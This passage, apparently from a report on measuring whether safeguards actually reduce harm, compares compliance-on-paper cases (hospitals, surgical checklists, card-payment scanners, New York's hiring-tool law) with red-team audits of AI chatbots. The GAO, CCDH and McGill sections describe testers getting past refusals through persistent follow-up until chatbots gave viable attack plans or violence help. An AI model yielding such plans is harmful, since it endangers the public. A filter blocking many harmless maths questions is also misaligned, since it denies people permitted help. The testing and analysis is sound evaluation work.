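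The 98.5% figure is a share of software flaws, while the 92% figure is a difference in insurance claims, many of which have nothing to do with software flaws. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that two methods reached nearly the same answer.

### Ransom payments and well-run firms

Some differences between firms never appear in a questionnaire. A well-run firm may have staff who notice odd behaviour quickly, managers who fund repairs, and backups that somebody has tried to restore. Security professionals call this maturity. If mature firms are also more likely to have MFA, comparing firms with and without it will overstate its benefit, because the difference will include the effects of these other strengths.

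Researchers can look for hidden maturity by checking whether a control predicts an outcome it should not affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. The ransom payments mentioned earlier are an example, because victims with MFA paid less often even though MFA doesn't restore locked files.

The payment rate was 69% with MFA and 81% without, a ratio of 0.85. If hidden maturity distorted incident rates by the same amount, correcting for it would shrink the 31% reduction that Marsh McLennan found for full MFA to 19% (0.69 / 0.85 = 0.81). This calculation is only illustrative, because maturity may affect the decision to pay much more or much less than it affects the chance of an attack.

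The ransom comparison isn't a perfect test either. Attackers often try to destroy backups before they demand money, and MFA on the backup system could stop them, so some of the difference may be due to MFA. The comparison also includes only firms that attackers got into. Attackers who got past MFA may have been more skilled and done more damage, which would make firms with MFA more likely to pay and hide some of MFA's benefit. With fewer than about 100 victims in each group, a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be chance.

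### The evidence that basic controls work

The best evidence that security measures do reduce incidents comes from *Empirically evaluating the effect of security precautions on cyber incidents* (Gandal and colleagues, 2023). In this survey, mentioned earlier, 42% of organisations with six basic measures reported an attack, against 80% of the others. Hajizada and colleagues (2026) call it "robust causal evidence" that adopting security products before an incident makes a data breach less likely. However, three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on the 2026 one, so this assessment is not independent.

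There is still good reason to take the result seriously, because several of the usual distortions would make the measures look less effective than they are. If organisations had adopted the measures after an attack, more of the adopters would have been victims. Organisations with better security also tend to notice attacks that others miss. Large or wealthy organisations have more reason to buy security, and more criminals target them.

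Carefulness works in the other direction, but it would need to be a very strong influence to produce the whole gap. Suppose the six measures do nothing, and that 30% of careful organisations and 90% of careless ones report an attack. To get 42% among adopters and 80% among the others, 80% of adopters would have to be careful, compared with only 17% of the others:

Adopters: 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 90% = 42%

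Others: 0.17 × 30% + 0.83 × 90% = 80%

A weaker influence could still account for part of the gap. Adjusting for size and industry would not remove it, because neither measures how careful an organisation is. To support a causal claim, researchers would need something that led some organisations to adopt the measures but was otherwise unrelated to attacks, such as a rule that applied only to some of them. In surveys where one person answers all the questions, a manager who wants the organisation to look good may also overstate its controls and leave out its attacks. This would link more controls with fewer attacks even if the controls did nothing.

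The survey seems to conflict with the 2018 product counts, which were no different for firms that later became ransomware victims. This may be partly because the two studies measured different things. The survey's six measures include a strong password policy, which is a practice and would never appear in a database of installed products. The outcomes also differ, because four in five organisations reported an attack within a year, so many of those attacks must have been minor, whereas ransomware attacks that firms have to disclose are rare and serious.

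Adopting basic measures together therefore probably reduces attacks, perhaps considerably, but the 38-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much. We also can't tell from the gap which of the six measures is responsible.

### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Controls recorded after the incidents | How victims and other firms differ now | Whether the controls came first |
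| Controls recorded before the incidents, at matched firms | Whether a check would have picked out the later victims | Whether the controls caused any difference |
| Difference-in-differences around an attack | How much an attack changes what firms install | Whether installing it prevents attacks |
| Claims from certified and uncertified firms | Which group claims less on a given policy | How much of the gap is due to the controls |
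| Simulation with known vulnerabilities | What the controls could stop if fully applied | How often attackers get in some other way |
| Survey of measures and attacks | Whether a set of measures goes with fewer reported attacks | The effect of one measure, or of carefulness |
| An outcome the control should not affect | Whether the groups differ in other ways | How far those differences distort the incident rate |

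## When organisations comply on paper

Selection and reverse causation can distort a comparison even if every organisation uses its controls properly, but many don't. Some take up a practice to satisfy customers, insurers or regulators without changing how anyone works. This is what sociologists call symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, where the practice becomes part of the daily routine.

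The health chatbot company would be a symbolic adopter if it turned on its filter only because a hospital group wouldn't sign a contract without one, left it in logging mode so that no customer would complain about blocked messages, and gave nobody the job of reading the log. This can happen without anyone lying, because the manager who shows the auditor the settings may sincerely believe that the filter protects people.

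### Why organisations adopt practices symbolically

In their classic 1977 explanation, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from the real work so as not to disrupt it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a house with an alarm sticker on the window and no alarm. The sticker may help, because burglars say that stickers put them off. A filter that only logs messages would deter far fewer people, since a user can send one message and find that it blocks nothing.

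Symbolic adoption is especially tempting when the effect of a practice is hard to see. Customers can check whether a company has a certificate, but they can't observe the overdoses that its safeguards prevent. If a filter that prevented two deaths a year among a million users stopped working, neither the company nor its customers would be likely to notice the difference.

Auditors can make compliance on paper a bigger problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Many AI audit standards also focus on management processes. Organisations often choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose customers by being strict.

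A check can therefore become less informative as passing it becomes more valuable. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have a working filter and a 5% yearly risk of a serious incident, while the other 700 have no filter and a 10% risk. At first, only the companies with a working filter pass a configuration check, so the relative risk for companies that pass, compared with those that fail, is 0.5. Large customers then start to demand a pass, and 600 of the 700 switch on a filter in logging mode, which records harmful content without blocking it. If the check tests only whether the filter is on, 900 companies now pass, with an average risk of 8.3%, and the relative risk rises to 0.83. The expected number of incidents stays at 85 a year, even though the pass rate has tripled.

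### Security technology in US hospitals

Angst and colleagues tried to measure the effect of symbolic adoption on data breaches at US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Their sample grew from 3,998 hospitals in the first year to 5,882 in the last, and included 938 breaches. For each hospital, they counted how many of ten security technologies it had, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

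No database records whether a hospital adopted its technology symbolically, so the researchers inferred it from the breaches. They used a growth mixture model, a statistical method for finding hidden groups whose outcomes change differently over time. In one group the likelihood of a breach rose steeply, and in the other it was fairly flat after 2006. The researchers called the first group symbolic adopters and the second substantive adopters.

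As the researchers had predicted from theories of symbolic adoption, hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group if they were small, old, for-profit or faith-based, belonged to a smaller hospital system, or were slow to adopt new technology. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but found that they were less likely to be.

The model relates technology to breaches through the odds of a breach, which are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one:

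Log odds of a breach = a + b × technologies + (c + d × technologies) × years since 2005

b is the effect of one more technology in 2005, and d is how much that effect changes each year. Each group has its own b and d. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published, rounded coefficients, assuming the effect changes steadily over time.

| Group | b | d | Change in odds per extra technology, 2005 | Change in odds per extra technology, 2013 |
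|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 0.38 | 0.02 (not significant) | +46% | +72% |
| Symbolic | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.06 | −11% | +43% |

With both groups combined, hospitals with more security technology had more breaches, although Angst and colleagues had expected them to have fewer. The researchers concluded that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective, because the relationship between technology and breaches worsened significantly only in the symbolic group. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, a university news article (Roddel, 2018), quotes Angst as saying that only certain types of hospital seem able to "reap the benefits" of more security systems.

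The coefficients don't show such a benefit. In the substantive group, each extra technology was associated with higher odds of a breach in every year, and the increase was larger than in the symbolic group. The researchers acknowledge that their results "do not suggest a performance gain for substantive adopters".

The comparison between the groups is also partly circular. The model grouped together hospitals with rising breach rates, so the symbolic group was bound to do badly whatever its attitude to security. The group also matched the predicted traits, which gives the label some independent support. But small, old hospitals may also have more breaches because they run outdated systems and can't afford specialists, even if they take security seriously.

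The way the researchers counted breaches makes the groups even harder to interpret. When a hospital system had a breach, they recorded one at every hospital in the system, reasoning that most systems share patient records. This gave them 515 breached hospitals from 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study using the same databases counted 234. They estimated that a for-profit hospital had about 83 times the odds of being in the symbolic group. A few breaches at large for-profit chains might help explain such an extreme figure.

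The symbolic group must also be small. In the model, its chance of a breach in 2013 is about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 hospitals had a breach that year. Even if all 121 were in the symbolic group, a breach rate of at least 38% would limit the group to about 320 hospitals, or 5% of the sample. Either symbolic adoption was rare or the model identified something narrower than symbolic adoption.

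The better-supported finding is that hospitals with more security technologies did not report fewer breaches. This doesn't seem to be because breaches led hospitals to adopt more technology, since the results changed little when the researchers compared technology in one year with breaches in later years. But hospitals with more technology may detect more of their breaches, hold more data or attract more attackers. Similarly, earlier product counts did not distinguish ransomware victims from other firms.

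### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams use a safety checklist to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in different countries reported that deaths nearly halved after the hospitals introduced it. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the months before 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards.

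| | 2009 study, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Yet the hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. Someone who saw only these compliance figures would have thought the policy was a complete success.

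One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported their own use, typically through a coordinator such as an operating-room nurse. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises doubts about the reported figures from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients with a complete checklist and did not fall for the rest. Urbach and colleagues point out that much of that gap probably reflects which patients got a complete checklist. For example, a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip it.

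Training may matter too. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist. A lack of training is therefore a good explanation for Ontario's result only if many of those efforts were superficial.

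The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have worked more carefully. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that deaths fell even though teams didn't complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in culture was responsible. If it was the culture, other hospitals could adopt the checklist without the change that had helped.

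Finally, the Ontario study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues reject low statistical power as an explanation because they studied more than 200,000 operations. That is enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one reported in 2009, but their 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. At Ontario's death rate, a 20% fall would mean about 150 fewer deaths per 106,000 operations, a large benefit for a one-page checklist. The best estimate, a 9% fall, would mean nearly 70 fewer.

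The evidence against a large effect on complications is stronger, because the interval runs from a 10% fall to a 3% rise. But Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative records, which is less reliable than reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada also objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods.

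The study therefore shows that near-universal reported use of checklists can come without anything like the benefit measured in the original trial, not that checklists are useless. Policymakers could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that every company that reports having a filter will get the results the filter achieved in a carefully run pilot.

### Scanners that certified a flawed shop

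Companies that handle payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Smaller online shops mostly show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and paying a scanning company to test their websites from outside every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the scanners by building an online shop with deliberate security flaws and ordering scans like any other customer.

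The shop had 35 flaws, of which a scanner could in principle detect 29 from outside. The standard required shops to fix 26 of those 29. After each scan, the researchers fixed only the flaws that the scanner reported as requiring a fix, then rescanned until the shop passed. They tested six scanners, four of them approved by the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which runs the scheme. Two of the approved scanners used the same technology and produced the same results.

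| Scanner | Yearly price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, best result | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Approved, cheapest | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Approved, two with shared technology | $495 and $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that should have failed. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. The most expensive scanner let through more flaws than one that cost less than a tenth as much.

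Some of these failures were technical. The scanners sent the shop tens of thousands of requests, apparently looking for flaws that they then missed. Other failures were in enforcement, much like leaving a filter in logging mode, where it records problems without blocking them. All six scanners detected that outsiders could connect to the shop's database, but only two required the researchers to fix this before passing the shop.

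Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company may earn more, because shops that keep failing may take their business elsewhere. Their experiment can't show whether this was why the companies let known flaws through. The council told them it warns or removes companies based on customers' feedback. That may catch companies whose scans are slow or give false alarms, but a shop that has passed easily has little reason to complain. The council also said it keeps changing its own test sites, to stop companies from learning to pass its approval test without getting better at finding flaws.

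The questionnaire is even harder to verify. The most comprehensive version for shops has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check only 31 of the answers.

The researchers also ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not see the certificates. The 86% figure also overstates how exposed many of the shops were. The most common flaw, found in 63% of shops, was not checking whether code loaded from other websites had changed, which an attacker can exploit only with some effort. A more serious flaw, sending sensitive information without encryption, affected 14%.

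Rahaman and colleagues tested whether a certificate means that a shop meets the standard, and with these scanners it often didn't. They did not go on to compare breaches at certified and uncertified shops. They note that the retailer Target was certified when it lost data on 40 million cards in 2013, but we can't infer much about the average risk from one breach.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

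New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers tools that score or rank job applicants. Employers who use one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply fully.

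*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only if a tool's output outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule a human, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

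The published impact ratios are a poor guide to the tools that employers actually use. Only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published result could cost much more.

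The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law went to the wrong place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years. It adds that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

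Auditors of AI systems may disagree just as widely about whether a rule applies and whether a document satisfies it. The city has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. An employer that gives up a biased tool has no audit to publish, so a count of published audits would miss the improvement. It would also miss the harm if the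 human recruiters who replaced the tool were more biased. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

### Random inspections that reduced injuries

Some inspections do reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

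The larger fall in costs suggests that the inspections also made injuries less serious. If the number of injuries fell by 9% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%.

Random selection makes this evidence much better than most comparisons of firms. Inspectors usually go where they expect danger, so inspected workplaces might have more injuries even if inspections helped. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a plan for a later study, warns that for this reason ordinary matching and statistical adjustment can give highly inaccurate results. Levine and colleagues also compared changes over time in the two groups, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study.

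These inspections differed from the checks that organisations satisfied on paper. Safety inspectors generally arrive without warning, so an employer can't prepare for a known date. They look at the machines and talk to workers as well as reading the safety policy. They can fine the employer and order it to fix a hazard, whereas an employer in New York can comply with Local Law 144 even if the result it publishes is bad. Inspectors also work for the state, so they don't lose customers by being strict.

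Levine and colleagues can't say which of these features mattered most, because the inspected workplaces got all of them together. Orders to fix hazards seem to reduce injuries most directly, but surprise and physical inspection probably help inspectors find the hazards. To create similar conditions for the health chatbot, a regulator could send it dangerous questions from ordinary accounts, without warning, and order the company to fix any safeguards that failed.

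The benefit might be smaller for AI misuse than for workplace accidents, because users may look for ways around a filter, whereas the danger from a saw doesn't change in response to its guard.

The study also doesn't show that passing an inspection predicts fewer injuries. Levine and colleagues compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, and the inspected group included both workplaces that passed and workplaces that failed. The inspections might have prevented injuries mainly at the workplaces that failed and had to make repairs. In that case, inspections would be well worth the money even if an insurer could learn very little from a pass.

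## AI safeguards tested while switched on

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran unannounced tests of this kind on AI products in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each gave investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The investigators' messages triggered safeguards on all four platforms, so the safeguards were switched on.

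Other groups have also tested AI products that had their safeguards switched on and so would presumably have passed a configuration check. These tests measure what a system writes or blocks, not harm. They can show that a safeguard let through something it should have stopped, but not how many people would have asked for it or what they would have done with the answer.

### GAO's covert tests

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the four platforms to each. Investigators tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which was which, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

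*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full GAO report, describes the procedure. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then wrote follow-up messages based on each system's answers. A test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it did not. All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 working hours.

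All four platforms refused the prewritten prompts, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that they all passed. But the investigators continued in the same product and got what they wanted. In the formula for harm prevented, detection and enforcement worked at first, but the hold rate was zero in all four attempts.

Action against the accounts came too late to stop a real attacker from copying the answers. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, but GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the deletions.

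### How GAO checked the plans

To assess the information, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited some of the suggested locations. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it.

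The investigators did not build a bomb or attack anything, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports mistakes discovered during site visits: one plan had roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. These mistakes are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who visited the sites could have noticed them and changed the plans.

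According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". All four tests used AI, so this estimate of the time saved isn't based on a comparison with people who planned the same attacks without it. GAO's investigators were also professionals who could ask an expert whether an answer was correct. Real attackers might give up sooner or believe a wrong answer, although some would be more skilled.

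GAO ran only one test per platform, so it can't say how often an attempt would succeed. But it showed that safeguards on four leading products could be working and still fail to stop a persistent user, so confirming that safeguards are enabled isn't enough to establish that they protect against misuse.

### What the companies replied

In their published replies, none of the four companies denied that a persistent user can sometimes get harmful information. According to Mascaro, Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, OpenAI welcomed the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that Anthropic objected to GAO's comparison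 between the models. Anthropic also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can be defeated.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. This is plausible, because AI companies replace their models every few months, but a new model can be worse at refusing requests the old one refused. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the current products to check the companies' claim.

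According to Brinsa, OpenAI wrote in its reply that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that 3 of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO obtained a viable attack plan in the same test.

FedScoop reports a similar breakdown from a company that GAO's Kevin Walsh did not name. The company looked at more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals, and a third redirected the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that GAO had still got the information it wanted.

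### Scoring responses and scoring conversations

OpenAI and GAO can both be right, because OpenAI counted responses that broke its policy, while GAO counted whole tests that produced a viable plan. All four GAO tests produced one.

The two scores differ partly because a single harmful response can make a whole conversation count as a failure. Suppose testers hold ten conversations with each of two chatbots, with 100 responses in each conversation, and each chatbot gives ten harmful responses in total. The first chatbot gives all ten in one conversation, and the second gives one in every conversation. Both have a response-level failure rate of 1%, but the first fails in 10% of conversations and the second in 100%.

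The response-level rate also depends on how much harmless material the testers include. If GAO's investigators had asked ChatGPT another 325 innocent questions and received harmless answers, OpenAI's rate would have halved to 0.5%, but an attacker could still have obtained the same material. Refusals lower the rate in the same way, so a transcript with 50 refusals before a harmful answer has a much lower rate than one where the harmful answer comes immediately.

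Finally, responses that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. Suppose a user tells the health chatbot that life isn't worth living, and an hour later asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. That dose is printed on the packet, so a grader who saw only the second exchange would pass the answer. Someone who read the whole conversation would want the chatbot to ask whether the user was safe. A content filter that checks each message separately will make the same mistake as the grader.

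OpenAI also graded answers against its own policy, whereas GAO asked whether the information would help an attacker. An answer that complies with the policy could still help someone plan an attack, for example by naming a public event or describing a building. So there may be fewer policy violations than answers that would help an attacker.

Scoring whole conversations is the better way to judge whether a determined person can get something dangerous, since that person wants the finished plan and won't mind refusals along the way. But conversation-level scores don't measure effort, so a chatbot that produces the plan after ten minutes fails just like one that produces it after eleven hours. Response-level scores are more useful to the engineers, who need to know which answers to fix. A company that publishes only one of the two scores leaves out important information, particularly if it doesn't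 say which one it published.

### Three platforms at their strictest settings

GAO could see that safeguards were active but not how the companies had set them. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* is closer to the situation of a company that rents a model and has to choose its own settings. Unit 42, Palo Alto's threat research team, compared the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it did not name. It used the same language model on each platform and turned on every relevant safety filter at its strictest setting, so all three would have passed an audit that checked whether safeguards were switched on.

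The testers sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. They took the malicious prompts from a public benchmark, selecting ones that had already gotten past an AI model's safeguards.

| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
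| 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

"Strictest" therefore meant quite different things on different platforms. Platform 1 missed nearly half of the malicious prompts. Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, but it also blocked 131 harmless prompts, 125 more than Platform 2. Of those 131, 95 were mathematics questions.

If a company received 100,000 messages, 100 of them malicious, and the rates stayed the same, Platform 1 would block 53 malicious messages and about 100 harmless ones. Platform 2 would block 91 and about 600, and Platform 3 would block 93 and about 13,100. Many companies would respond to the complaints by loosening Platform 3's filter or setting it to log messages instead of blocking them, so it might then protect less than Platform 2.

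The output filters blocked only two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. The model often refused malicious prompts that got past the input filters, which left the output filters with nothing to block, so these low counts don't mean the output filters were useless. Scores for output filters are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many harmful responses reached them.

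Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if customers think the built-in filters are inadequate. That incentive probably didn't shape the whole study, because Platform 2 did well, but no one can repeat the comparison without knowing which platforms it covered. Unit 42 also finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed their filters many times since. Still, the study shows that two filters with equivalent settings can have very different detection and false-positive rates, and nothing about newer filters makes that less likely.

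### Ten chatbots and two teenage accounts

In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violence. They posed as two 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings at places of worship, and collected 720 responses from ten chatbots.

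Perplexity helped identify targets and weapons in 100% of its tests and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

These results are more worrying than GAO's in one respect, because GAO's investigators had to get past refusals, whereas several of these chatbots mostly did not refuse. An account that gives its age as 13 should also get whatever extra protection a company has for children. The range from 100% to less than half suggests that companies could have done much better with methods that already existed, as CCDH also concludes.

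CCDH campaigns for regulation of technology companies and chose the scenarios itself. The responses it collected don't show how often real teenagers ask such questions, or whether the answers contained anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. The companies' replies were similar to those GAO received. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI said it displays disclaimers that its conversations are fictional.

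A safeguard can produce the right output and still not prevent harm. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in a mass shooting at a secondary school in British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and that it had flagged and banned the account in June 2025. OpenAI's account monitoring would have passed a test in this case, because the system detected the misuse and staff acted on it. A victim's family alleges in a lawsuit that about a dozen employees wanted to alert the police. OpenAI said the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

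### The Canadian audit

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University, is the most informative comparison of whole products. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill. They excluded the seventh, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status. They ran 420 conversations in English and French, each with several attempts to get harmful content. In 145 of them (35%), the product eventually produced the harmful content in full. These include conversations in which the product refused earlier attempts.

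Where they could, they tested both the developer version of each product, which other companies use to build applications, and the consumer app, which can have extra filters, hidden instructions and age checks.

| Product | Developer version: harmful content produced | Consumer app: harmful content produced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | Refused reliably |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
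| Gemini | 62% | 67% |

The health chatbot company would rent a developer version, so the first column matters most to it. The 2% for Claude is one conversation out of 60 and comes from Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On these figures, the company's choice of model could easily matter more than its choice of filter. A newer version of Gemini did no better than the old one, so a customer can't assume an update will fix the problem.

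Steel and colleagues wanted to measure how much safety the consumer app's extra safeguards add. They could not do this for ChatGPT because the app mostly used a smaller model than the one they had tested through the developer version, and sometimes a more powerful one. The fall from 62% to 38% might come from the app's safeguards, the change of model, or both. For Gemini, they concluded that the app added essentially no protection.

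Language affected some results too. Gemini's developer version produced harmful content in 77% of English conversations but 47% of French ones. ChatGPT's rates were closer, at 67% and 57%. The settings were the same in both languages, so a company serving English and French speakers could pass a single check and still protect the two groups differently.

Meta AI had one of the worst results in the CCDH tests and one of the best in the Canadian audit. Meta said it had fixed the problem, and it may have, since Steel and colleagues found that a classifier now blocks harmful requests before the model can answer. But the audits also covered different harms and scored them differently. CCDH counted any help with targets or weapons, whereas the Canadian audit counted only harmful content produced in full. Measuring how much Meta AI has improved would require running the CCDH scenarios again.

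The audit also did not measure false positives, so a chatbot that refused every message would get a perfect score. Steel and colleagues reason that companies already have a commercial incentive to avoid blocking harmless requests, because frustrated users leave, but have no such incentive to prevent harm that nobody traces back to the chatbot. That is a sensible reason to concentrate on harmful answers, but the audit does not show how many harmless questions Meta AI's classifier blocks, and the researchers describe that classifier as blunt.

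### Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

An audit of Instagram tested more directly whether the safety features Meta had announced for teenagers worked. In September 2025, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, the academic group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several child safety charities published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. They used test accounts to try 47 of the features, and rated 8 as working, 9 as working with limitations, and 30 as ineffective or no longer available.

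Meta announced 47 safeguards, of which 17 gave at least some protection. A configuration check would have caught those of the other 30 that had disappeared, but not those that were switched on and easy to get around. Because the rating combines the two kinds of failure, the figure of 30 doesn't show how many of these failures a careful check of settings would have caught.

Meta rejected the report, saying it misrepresented how the tools work and how families use them. It also said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Some of the disagreement is about standards, since a tool that an adult tester can defeat in a few minutes may still protect a 13-year-old who never tries to. Filters should likewise be better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse.

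### The same model with and without a classifier

None of these audits can show how much worse the products would have been without their safeguards. To measure that, testers have to compare the same model with the safeguard on and off. When companies have done this, some safeguards have proved very effective.

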